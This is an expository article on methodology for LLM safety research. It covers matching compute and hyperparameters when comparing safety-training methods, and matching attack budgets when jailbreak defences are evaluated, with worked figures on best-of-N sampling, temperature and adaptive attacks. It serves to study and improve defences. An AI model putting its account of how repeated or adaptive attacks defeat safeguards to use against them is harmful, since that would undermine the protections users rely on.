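Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, add candidates. Five runs with four checkpoints each give a team 20 models to choose from. The expected gain from picking the best one is smaller than with 20 independent runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. A team can prevent the problem by setting a rule in advance, such as "use the last checkpoint" or "use the one with the lowest unsafe-response rate on the validation prompts", and applying it to both conditions.

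### When the learning rate decides the winner

Hyperparameters can change a result much more than random seeds do. Hu and colleagues propose a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training technique that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Their variant weights the reasoning and the final answer separately. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with it at five learning rates.

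| Learning rate | Average attack success | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7% | 51.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9% | 50.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9% | 26.1% |

Standard DPO had an attack success rate of 1.0% on the same model, so the new method does better than standard DPO at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and worse at half that rate. The main comparison uses the higher rate and the same attacks as this table. Hu and colleagues point out that standard DPO is also highly sensitive to the learning rate, so a fair test would give it the same five trials.

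The new method had a larger lead on Llama-2-7B, where it scored 3.4% and standard DPO scored 9.1%. This 5.7-point gap is still smaller than the 7-point range in the table, although the two models may not be equally sensitive.

Giving each method the same number of trials can still be unfair if one has more settings to search. The new method, for example, has an additional scaling factor, although this made little difference because attack success stayed between 0.57% and 0.69% at all four values tested. When an extra setting does matter, researchers could allow extra trials for it and count them toward the method's compute budget.

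More training can also favour the competing method. Hu and colleagues compared their method with STAIR-DPO-3, which is trained with three rounds of fine-tuning and DPO. Hu and colleagues' model, trained for one round from a base model, had lower attack success (0.8% against 1.3%) but also much lower general accuracy (58% against 71%). They argue that the comparison should take into account STAIR's additional training. That is reasonable for the safety result, but the accuracy gap probably has more to do with starting points, because STAIR began from a model that already had instruction training.

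### Early stopping and weight decay

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered these problems before the current language-model safety methods appeared. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by altering its training images to fool it and teaching it to classify them correctly anyway. The original version finds these alterations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. Researchers later claimed that several newer algorithms produced more robust models.

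*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that stopping training early, which requires no new algorithm, could match virtually all of the gains newer methods had made over the original PGD method. Robustness to attacks on test images peaked during training and then got worse, so the researchers used an earlier checkpoint of the PGD-trained model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this lowered the error rate under one type of attack from 31.1% to 28.4%, with less training.

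In this case, training both conditions for the same number of steps would not have made the comparison fair, because the baseline was at a disadvantage from being trained too long. An algorithm that overfits more slowly would look better at the final checkpoint, even if both methods had reached the same peak. The comparison needs a common rule for choosing the checkpoint, applied to validation images rather than test images.

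In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) then examined the other settings that researchers had used when proposing new defences, and found them highly inconsistent, even for basic choices such as the training schedule. Slightly changing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, could reduce accuracy under attack by more than 7%. They warn that such a difference could outweigh the improvement claimed for a proposed method. When they reimplemented earlier defences with a single baseline setting, they achieved new state-of-the-art results.

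The size of these effects may differ between image classifiers and language models, but the reimplemented defences illustrate that a method may look outdated only because its settings were poor. Researchers cannot tell whether this is the case without tuning the method again.

### Retraining a rival on the same prompts

The gain from ThinkSafe, a recent method for reasoning models, shrank under a matched control but did not disappear. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) first tell a model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They record the reasoning and refusal it writes, use a safety classifier to remove unsafe examples, and train the model to give the same response without the hint. They also train it on answers to harmless prompts, generated without a hint, to help preserve its other abilities.

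Lee and colleagues trained most of the rival methods with the settings from their original papers. This is commonly considered fair, but it meant that the methods received very different amounts of training. The safety average in the table is the mean of four rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks and refusals of harmless prompts on a fourth. Lower is better, and Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before any of this training.

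| Method | Training examples | Epochs | Safety average on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePath | 400 | 4 | 20.7% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 5 | 15.4% |
| SafeKey | 1,000 | 5 | 17.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 5 | 23.0% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 3 | 29.4% |
| ThinkSafe | Up to 40,000 | 3 | 4.5% |

SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first". In the original comparison, it processed 1,600 examples over four epochs, while ThinkSafe processed nearly 120,000 over three. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained SafePath on ThinkSafe's full set of prompts. Its safety average, where lower is better, fell from 20.65% to 11.50%, compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe.

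Lee and colleagues call these figures harm rates, although they include refusals of harmless prompts. On the three harmful-prompt benchmarks alone, the average harmful-answer rate was 27.1% for the original SafePath, 14.7% for the retrained version and 5.6% for ThinkSafe. Matching the prompts removed about 58% of the gap between the original SafePath and ThinkSafe, but a reader of the main results would have credited the whole gap to ThinkSafe's idea. The remaining 9 percentage points are good evidence that ThinkSafe makes better use of the same prompts than SafePath does.

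The control matches the number of prompts but not the number of training tokens. SafePath trains on only a few words per harmful prompt, while ThinkSafe trains on whole passages of reasoning and refusal. Removing this extra text would make little sense because it is central to ThinkSafe's idea. The control also covers only one rival method and one model. STAR-1 and SafeKey still had about a fortieth as many examples as ThinkSafe.

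SafeChain already used the same prompts and number of epochs as ThinkSafe, but its training answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters. Although these answers took a lot of compute to generate, training Qwen3-8B on them raised its harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. A larger dataset did not always give better results either. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, STAR-1 used 1,000 examples and had a safety average of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for ThinkSafe (lower is better).

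The same classifier, Llama-Guard-3, filtered ThinkSafe's training examples and measured the harmful-answer rates in its evaluation, so the two overlap somewhat. The overlap probably had little effect on Qwen3-8B. The filter removed only 0.16% of the responses to harmful prompts, and filtering with a different classifier gave a safety average of 5.05%.

To test whether the hint was necessary, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt without it, kept a prompt only if all five were safe, and trained on one of the five. The safety average was 21.3%, so extra sampling alone did not help. But this rule discards most of the prompts the model could learn from. If a model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, all five answers will be safe only 8% of the time. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe answer would have retained 99% of such prompts and made a stronger baseline.

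GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new answers throughout training, also used far more compute than ThinkSafe. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including data generation. ThinkSafe still had the better safety average (29.7% against 37.0%, where lower is better), although better-tuned GRPO might have narrowed the gap.

### Changing the order of the examples

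Kumar and colleagues kept the number of training steps equal from the outset. They wanted to know whether DPO produces safer models when easy examples come before hard ones. They defined an example as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. All the methods used the same examples, which another model had checked for mislabelled pairs.

The method makes two changes to standard DPO. It samples from a pool that starts with the easiest examples and gradually expands, and it divides training into three stages, updating the reference model after each. The reference model is a frozen copy that DPO uses to limit how far the trained model can drift. Each stage lasts as many epochs as all of standard training but uses a third of the data, so the total number of steps is the same. One of the three models, Yi-1.5-9B, was trained for fewer steps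 with the new method because the full number slightly reduced quality.

The comparison included an earlier method for each change, so it approximates a complete two-by-two design. The table shows harmful-response rates averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

| | Random sampling | Easy-to-hard sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 23.5% | 13.9% |
| Three stages | 19.1% | 9.9% |

Easy-to-hard sampling lowered the rate by about 9 or 10 points in both rows, and using three stages lowered it by about 4 points in both columns. The two effects roughly add in percentage points, and extra steps cannot explain either one. The results are averages over three seeds rather than the best run, and the team used its validation set only to choose the number of stages.

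The comparison was still not equal in every respect, because every condition used the same learning rate and the same penalty for drifting from the reference model, whether or not those values suited it. Updating the reference model lets the trained model move further from its starting point, and a smaller penalty would do the same in standard DPO. Tuning the baseline's penalty might therefore have recovered some of the 4 points, but it probably couldn't account for the effect of easy-to-hard sampling, which also appeared with a fixed reference model.

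The method also needed less data. On both models tested, it matched or beat standard DPO when trained on 75% of the examples that DPO used. With 50%, it was still ahead on LLaMA-3-8B but fell behind on Qwen3-8B. These runs used a single seed, so small differences between them mean little.

### Two comparisons at OpenAI

Developers rarely change only one thing between two products, so comparing products reveals little about the effect of any single change. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* by testing a new form of safety training on two pairs of OpenAI models. The older form rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The new form, safe-completion training, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the scores. An answer rated 0 for safety therefore scores 0 overall,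 while a safe partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal.

The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. For the controlled pair, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, using the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data outside safety training. Human reviewers compared each pair's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

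| | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answers rated more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness lead was almost the same in both pairs, at 23 and 24 points, so the new training is enough to produce a lead of this size without the other changes in GPT-5. The safety lead was 3 points in the controlled pair and 5 in the production pair.

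The safety results differed more when a model graded the answers to about 9,000 prompts. On openly malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3, while the two controlled models were about equally safe. On prompts with unclear intent, the new training improved safety in both pairs. In a further test on 620 biology prompts, the controlled models were equally safe, while GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3.

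Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion especially well, which would be an interaction between the training method and the model. But GPT-5 might also have been safer than o3 on malicious prompts if both had received refusal training. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to test a refusal-trained GPT-5, the missing cell in the two-by-two design.

Even the controlled result comes from one model of each kind, and its error bars are standard errors of the mean, which do not cover variation between training runs. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same method would differ by 2.3 points on average. The 3-point lead in safety is not much larger than that, and Yuan and colleagues describe the controlled models as matched on safety in the human evaluation. The 23-point lead in helpfulness is much harder to attribute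 to chance.

### Benchmarks that follow training compute

The controls so far concern compute spent on safety training, but more general training can also raise a safety score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with general ability and training compute across dozens of models. It defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

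To measure general ability, they took each model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. It explained about 71% of the variance among chat models. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this ability score, using Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same models. They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute for 21 of the 26 chat models, using public compute figures or the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

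The correlation with training compute was 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks often used to measure alignment. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was more correlated with training compute than the capability benchmarks typically were with each other.

These two benchmarks measure which answers people or model judges prefer, so they are closer to tests of helpfulness than to measures of how often a model responds unsafely. The correlations don't prove that compute caused the higher scores, because developers who can afford more training can probably also afford better data and more preference tuning. Because of the correlations, though, a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence for a model's safety method unless the comparison includes models with similar training compute. Ren and colleagues recommend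 reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate highly.

More recent results from Lee and colleagues show how much this can vary even between tests of harmful requests. The table gives the harmful-answer rates of the original Qwen3 models, before Lee and colleagues applied any safety methods.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
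|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 66.5% | 36.1% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 52.8% | 51.1% | 43.0% | 38.4% | 35.1% | 36.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gives over 90% fewer harmful answers than the smallest model on StrongREJECT, but only about 25% fewer on WildJailbreak. A safety method tested on a larger model than its baseline would therefore appear very effective on the first benchmark and only modestly effective on the second. Neither rate improves beyond 14 billion parameters. The developer may also have trained the sizes differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

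Kumar and colleagues found the opposite trend in the same family of models. They applied standard DPO to three sizes of Qwen3 with the built-in safety training removed, and harmful responses were much more common in the larger models. The easy-to-hard method kept the rate of harmful responses between 2% and 8% at every size. With standard DPO, the rate was 1.6 points higher than with the easy-to-hard method at 1.7 billion parameters and 29 points higher at 8 billion. The same number of training steps takes nearly five times as much compute on the larger model, so the standard DPO run that used more compute produced the less safe model.

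These were single runs, and standard DPO on Qwen3-8B varied considerably between seeds, but a gap of 29 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Together with the late-training decline in image classifiers and the damage from SafeChain's 40,000 examples, it means that researchers who want to correct an unequal comparison have to give the baseline the extra training and measure the result, rather than assume it would have become safer.

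## Unequal attack effort when defences are tested

Attackers' budgets can also be unequal when researchers compare defences. A defence that faces fewer attack attempts than another can look safer even if it isn't.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All K attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

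1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate the formula with p = 1%. With 90 attempts, at least one succeeds about 60% of the time, and with 400, about 98% of the time, although the defence is equally strong in both cases. Because an attacker needs only one unsafe answer, extra attempts help in the same way that extra samples help best-of-n with a perfect selector find a safe one.

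Suppose one defence lets through 2% of attack attempts and another lets through 1%. If the first is tested with 10 attempts per request and the second with 90, the attack success rates are 18% and 60%, so the weaker defence appears more than three times as safe. With 90 attempts each, the rates would be 84% and 60%.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

Like the formula for best-of-n, this one is misleading if it is applied to an average success rate when some requests are harder than others. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average is 1%, but 90 attempts per request succeed on only 42% of requests.

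Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, describe how the chance of success varies across requests. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

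where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The smaller α is, the more requests have almost no chance of success, and the more slowly extra attempts help the attacker. If the success rate S at n attempts is already known, a simpler version estimates the rate at N attempts as 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

Two defences that score equally at one attack budget may not be equally safe at another. For example, two defences might both have an attack success rate of 40% at 100 attempts. If α is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, the formula predicts rates of 52% and 76% at 1,000 attempts.

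Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict attack success at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. With either error, the method could estimate what a more persistent attacker could do from relatively few attempts. However, the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it may not suit attacks that are adjusted after earlier failures.

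### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a precisely defined quantity. To define it, researchers have to specify which answers count as unsafe, which population of harmful requests they are interested in, and what conditions the attacker works under, including available resources. They also need an aggregation rule that turns the results of individual attempts into a verdict on each request, such as "at least one success in 50 attempts".

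The same attack data can give different success rates depending on how attempts are scored. Suppose an attack has ten variants and each succeeds on a different tenth of the requests. The average attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and so does the best single variant, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every request. Papers have reported all three figures as attack success rates, but only the last measures how many requests a persistent attacker can eventually get through.

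Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). If one defence faces one attempt per request and another faces 50, the comparison lacks conceptual coherence, and neither a perfect judge nor more test requests would fix it.

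A comparison can be invalid even when the budgets match. The expected reported success rate is t × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true success rate, t is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes a different mix of the two kinds of error on each, so it reports rates of 60% and 46%. A comparison can also be invalid because the requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study and found only one that would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if answered.

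A defence that faces more attempts also accumulates more false alarms from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would report a successful attack on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every answer was safe.

### What repeated sampling can do alone

The comparison of 89% and 31% success rates described earlier comes from a study by Yangsibo Huang, Gupta and colleagues. The first attack generated 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, while the second ran 500 optimisation steps and then generated a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also try 392 of the second attack's 500 candidate prompts.

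They then tested whether the sampling settings themselves mattered, using the same 100 harmful requests and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each request at each of the original 49 settings and at two higher temperatures. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for single responses stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

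This happened because a higher temperature spread the risk over more requests. Attacks became less likely to succeed on many requests, but gained a small chance of success on others where they had almost none. As an extreme example, if a model always gave an unsafe answer to 20% of requests and never to the rest, attacks would succeed on 20% of requests regardless of the number of attempts. If every request instead had a 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt, the success rate for a single attempt would still be 20%, but 49 attempts would succeed on practically every request. A defence that made answers more random could therefore look harmless in a single-response test but be much weaker against an attacker who keeps trying.

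Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the increase came from combining varied sampling with many attempts, not from the settings themselves. The evidence is less clear for the smaller chat model, whose single-response rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

They also repeated the baseline from a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which had allowed each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but the baseline only one. The baseline sent the harmful request unchanged and succeeded 31% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter chat model. With 50 responses sampled at a high temperature, it succeeded 83% of the time. The best of the 17 attacks reportedly succeeded 88% of the time, so resampling accounts for most of its apparent lead of 57 points. The remaining gap of 5 points is unreliable because the two studies used different judges.

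Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They tested 50 unchanged requests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and none succeeded with one response each. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50% when a model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. A check that only looked for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because incoherent answers passed it. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%, so some of the increase appears to be real and the rest comes from scoring errors.

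### Rankings that change with the budget

In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, changing how two attacks searched for an unsafe answer reversed their ranking. On the model Vicuna-7B, an iterative attack could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses per request. It succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, while a simpler attack with one response per request succeeded on 32%. When the researchers limited the iterative attack to one search of up to five rounds and gave the simpler attack five responses, the iterative attack's success rate fell to 16% and the simpler attack's rose to 66%.

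Nguyen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the reversal came from the number of responses, because the iterative attack also had fewer starting points, which limited the prompts it could explore. The new limits did not equalise total compute, because the iterative attack also makes model calls to revise and assess its prompts. With 50 requests, both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. But the researchers did not repeat the complete runs to measure other sources of variation.

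Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one ranks higher can depend on how large that number is. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini trailed another after one attempt but led it after 15 attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks under shared limits on calls to the target model. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attack guided by a second model had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for a low-compute attack based on random variation. After 100 calls, the low-compute attack was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%.

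Even under equal limits, two researchers who use different attacks could reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer. With up to 100 calls per request, the same low-compute attack succeeded on 71.0% of requests against the more resistant of two gpt-oss models (open models from OpenAI) and on 54.5% against GPT-4o. The attack guided by a second model succeeded on 22.5% against the gpt-oss model and 85.0% against GPT-4o.

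### Counting attack effort in FLOP

A single attempt can also take far more compute with one type of attack than with another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure an attack's budget in FLOP. They count the compute used by the target model, any model that assists the attacker, gradient calculations and the judge.

One study tested three types of attack on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request and ten random seeds. The attack that needs the least compute uses ready-made templates, the next uses a second model, and the one that needs the most requires access to the target's weights. On a base model with no safety training, all three succeeded on every request, but the weight-access attack needed 6.4 times as much compute as the template attack to succeed on half of them.

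For each step limit from one to ten that they tested, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average FLOP spent per request. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve, which they summarise with two numbers:

- Compute to 50% risk is the average FLOP per request at the first step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far.
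- Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of compute. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the compute at the largest step limit, which gives the average risk. The reported values appear to divide by that compute a second time, which gives a rate per trillion FLOP.

Compute to 50% risk depends heavily on the threshold. An attack that succeeds on 50% of requests at the last step gets a finite score, while one that succeeds on 49% gets an infinite one. Average efficiency avoids this jump but is harder to interpret.

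### Later training that weakened a defence

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied these measures to four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model received supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives compute to 50% risk in trillions of FLOP, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

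| Training stage | Cheap attack | Mid-priced attack | Costly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| SFT | 52.4 (50%) | Never (42%) | Never (31%) |
| DPO | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| RLVR | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

The model was most robust after SFT, and the later stages made it easier to attack. Comparing only the base and final models would show that training had made the low-effort attack require 2.8 times as much effort, but SFT alone had made it require 5.7 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO may have overfitted to preference data with few adversarial examples, and that RLVR may have given too little weight to refusals. They did not test either explanation.

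In this case, the success rates after ten steps rank the training stages in the same order, so a conventional test would also have found the decline. The compute figures also show how much effort each attack needed. For example, neither the medium-compute nor the high-compute attack succeeded on half the requests after SFT, but the medium-compute attack was seven times as efficient.

### Safety training judged by three attacks

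The type of attack mattered more when Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety. Each cell shows the result for Qwen3-4B, followed by the result for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Compute is in trillions of FLOP, and efficiency is in thousandths of risk per trillion FLOP.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | Average efficiency | Success after ten steps |
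|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 21.2 → 24.5 | 22.1 → 16.0 | 86% → 83% |
| Mid-priced | 31.3 → 44.8 | 16.6 → 7.6 | 98% → 75% |
| Costly | Never → 189.0 | 0.9 → 2.1 | 36% → 67% |

The safety training helped modestly against the least compute-intensive attack and more against the intermediate one, but it made the model considerably more vulnerable to the most compute-intensive one. Even against the intermediate attack, the original model was more robust at low compute, and the safety-trained model became more robust only as compute increased.

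The main pattern also appeared on a second benchmark of 100 requests. The high-compute attack's success rate rose from 28% to 63%, while the mid-compute attack's fell from 96% to 74%. The two benchmarks share some requests, so this is not a fully independent replication. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained attacks in ordinary language rather than the unusual text the high-compute attack produces. This is plausible, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

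The benefit also varied by topic, which an average over all requests would hide. Against the safety-trained model, the low-compute attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk in the most resistant category as in the least resistant one. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the original.

Ten steps is a small budget for a low-compute attack, and these comparisons provide little evidence about attackers who can run hundreds. The compute figures may also include work that an attacker wouldn't need. The low-compute attack took 8.2 trillion FLOP to reach 50% risk on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 9.2 trillion on the Tulu 3 base model, which has 16 times as many. Most of the measured compute therefore probably came from the 8-billion-parameter judge that read each answer. Attackers who can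 recognise a useful answer themselves wouldn't need the judge, so the real gap between low-compute and high-compute attacks could be wider.

### Defences that make each query more expensive

Counting FLOP can also make a model look more robust simply because it takes more compute to run. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the larger one took 20 times as many FLOP to attack with the compute-intensive method. Some of this difference reflected real resistance, because the attack's success rate after ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger. But each step also took more FLOP on the larger model, and would have even if both models were equally resistant.

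The same problem arises with defences that add compute to every query. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defences that avoid fine-tuning often need several passes through the model or calls to other models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that iterative defences add substantial compute to each query, while simple rule-based checks add little. Longer reasoning before the answer also adds compute.

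A defence that generates eight answers and returns one at random is useless. If each query succeeds 2% of the time without the defence, it also succeeds 2% of the time with it. An attacker with enough compute for 80 ordinary answers can make 80 queries to the undefended system and succeeds on 80% of requests. Against the defended system, the same compute allows only 10 queries, and the success rate is 18%. The defence therefore appears to prevent more than three-quarters of successful attacks when the comparison is made at equal FLOP, even though it prevents none at equal numbers of queries.

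The relevant comparison depends on who pays for the extra answers. If a company hosts the model, the company pays for the computation, and the attacker faces prices, rate limits and the risk of losing an account. The defence might still deter attackers if the company raises its prices or if queries become much slower. If attackers run an open model on their own hardware, they pay for the computation themselves, but they can usually remove a defence that isn't part of the model's weights. Counting the defence's computation towards their budget makes sense only if they can't avoid it.

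He and colleagues count calls to the target model, because every attack without access to the weights has to make them and providers often restrict them. Researchers can also count calls directly, whereas they usually can't determine the FLOP used by a closed model. He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's own model separately. A combined count would hide that some attacks succeed with few calls to the target only by making many calls to the attacker's model.

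*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives each attack the same number of queries against every defence. This is a good test of whether a defence makes answers safer, but it would miss any deterrent effect from higher prices or longer waiting times. Researchers could measure that effect separately by giving attackers equal money or time.

Another option is to calculate how much budget the attacker uses per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the attack success rate, then divides the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. A ratio of 2 means each success takes twice as much budget against the defended model. For the useless defence above, the ratio would be 1 if the budget is measured in queries and 8 if it is measured in FLOP.

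If all requests are equally difficult and the attacker stops after the first success, the limit on attempts per request does not affect the average number of attempts per success. When each attempt succeeds with probability p and the limit is K, the attacker makes an average of [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ] / p attempts per request. Dividing this by the success rate, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, leaves 1/p. The limit does matter when some requests are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the other half. Each success then takes about 25 attempts with a limit of 10 and 110 with a limit of 100. Testing the undefended model with the lower limit and the defended model with the higher one would make the defence appear to increase the attempts needed per success more than fourfold, even if it did nothing.

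None of these units measures the effort of designing an attack for a particular defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and achieved success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported almost no failures. Two defences can face the same number of queries and the same FLOP even if only one faces an attacker who has studied how it works. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their own attacks to the models they tested, and they expect the models would have looked less robust if they had.

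## Building a compute-matched baseline

A compute-matched baseline is a simple comparison method that has the same compute budget as the method under test and a sensible way to spend it. Building and using one takes seven steps:

1. State the claim that the experiment should support.
2. Choose the unit of compute.
3. List every cost that counts in that unit.
4. Measure how much the method actually used.
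5. Give the baseline the same amount and a good way to spend it.
6. Run both conditions on the same prompts.
7. Test the paired difference.

An invented example illustrates these steps. A team has built a self-revision method for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model drafts an answer, checks it for harm and rewrites it several times. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the method leaves 85 final answers unsafe, compared with 200 when the same model answers each prompt once without revision. The team wants to report that self-revision lowers the unsafe-response rate by 11.5 percentage points.

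### The claim and the direction of mismatch

The 11.5-point figure is right for a claim about the whole method, including its extra compute, as long as the team reports that compute alongside it. To make a claim about self-revision itself, the team needs a baseline with the same compute budget.

Compute budgets seldom match exactly, but some mismatches don't invalidate a comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing single models with multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages. Researchers can credit the multi-agent system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that uses at least as much compute. They can rule out a gain if a baseline does at least as well with no more compute. If the baseline uses less compute and does worse, the result is undetermined. The typical published comparison, which uses one plain answer as the baseline,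 is undetermined for this reason.

The same framework lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Before they see any results, researchers declare which of these they will match. Otherwise they could try all six and report the one that makes their method look best.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared against a baseline that drew several samples. A new experiment shows that beating a baseline with a smaller budget can mean little. Each agent held part of the evidence, and debate between the agents beat a pool of independent answers with a lower budget. But the debate did worse than a placebo with mismatched content, and worse than guessing among the four options.

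### What each unit hides

No single unit captures everything that a safety method uses.

| Unit | Useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Comparing procedures on one model | Text the model has to read; differences in model size |
| Total tokens | Including long prompts and shared drafts | Whether the tokens are new text or the same prompt again |
| Model calls | Simple counting, including on closed models | The length of each call and the size of the model |
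| FLOP | Comparing models of different sizes, or training with answering | Waiting time, prices and human labour |
| Money | Decisions about deployment | Discounts and price changes; how much computation the price covers |
| Elapsed time | Services where users wait | Work done in parallel; differences in hardware and load |

A debate illustrates how far two of these units can diverge. Suppose K agents each answer T times, and from the second round each agent also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1. If r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model generates, as opposed to reads, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that one debate uses as many total tokens as this number of independent samples:

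k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, with 100-token prompts and 300-token answers. The answer then makes up a fraction r = 0.75 of the tokens in an independent sample. The debate makes nine calls and generates as much text as nine independent answers, but the agents also read each other's answers, which uses as many tokens as nine more samples. A baseline matched on total tokens should therefore have k = 9 + 9 = 18 independent answers.

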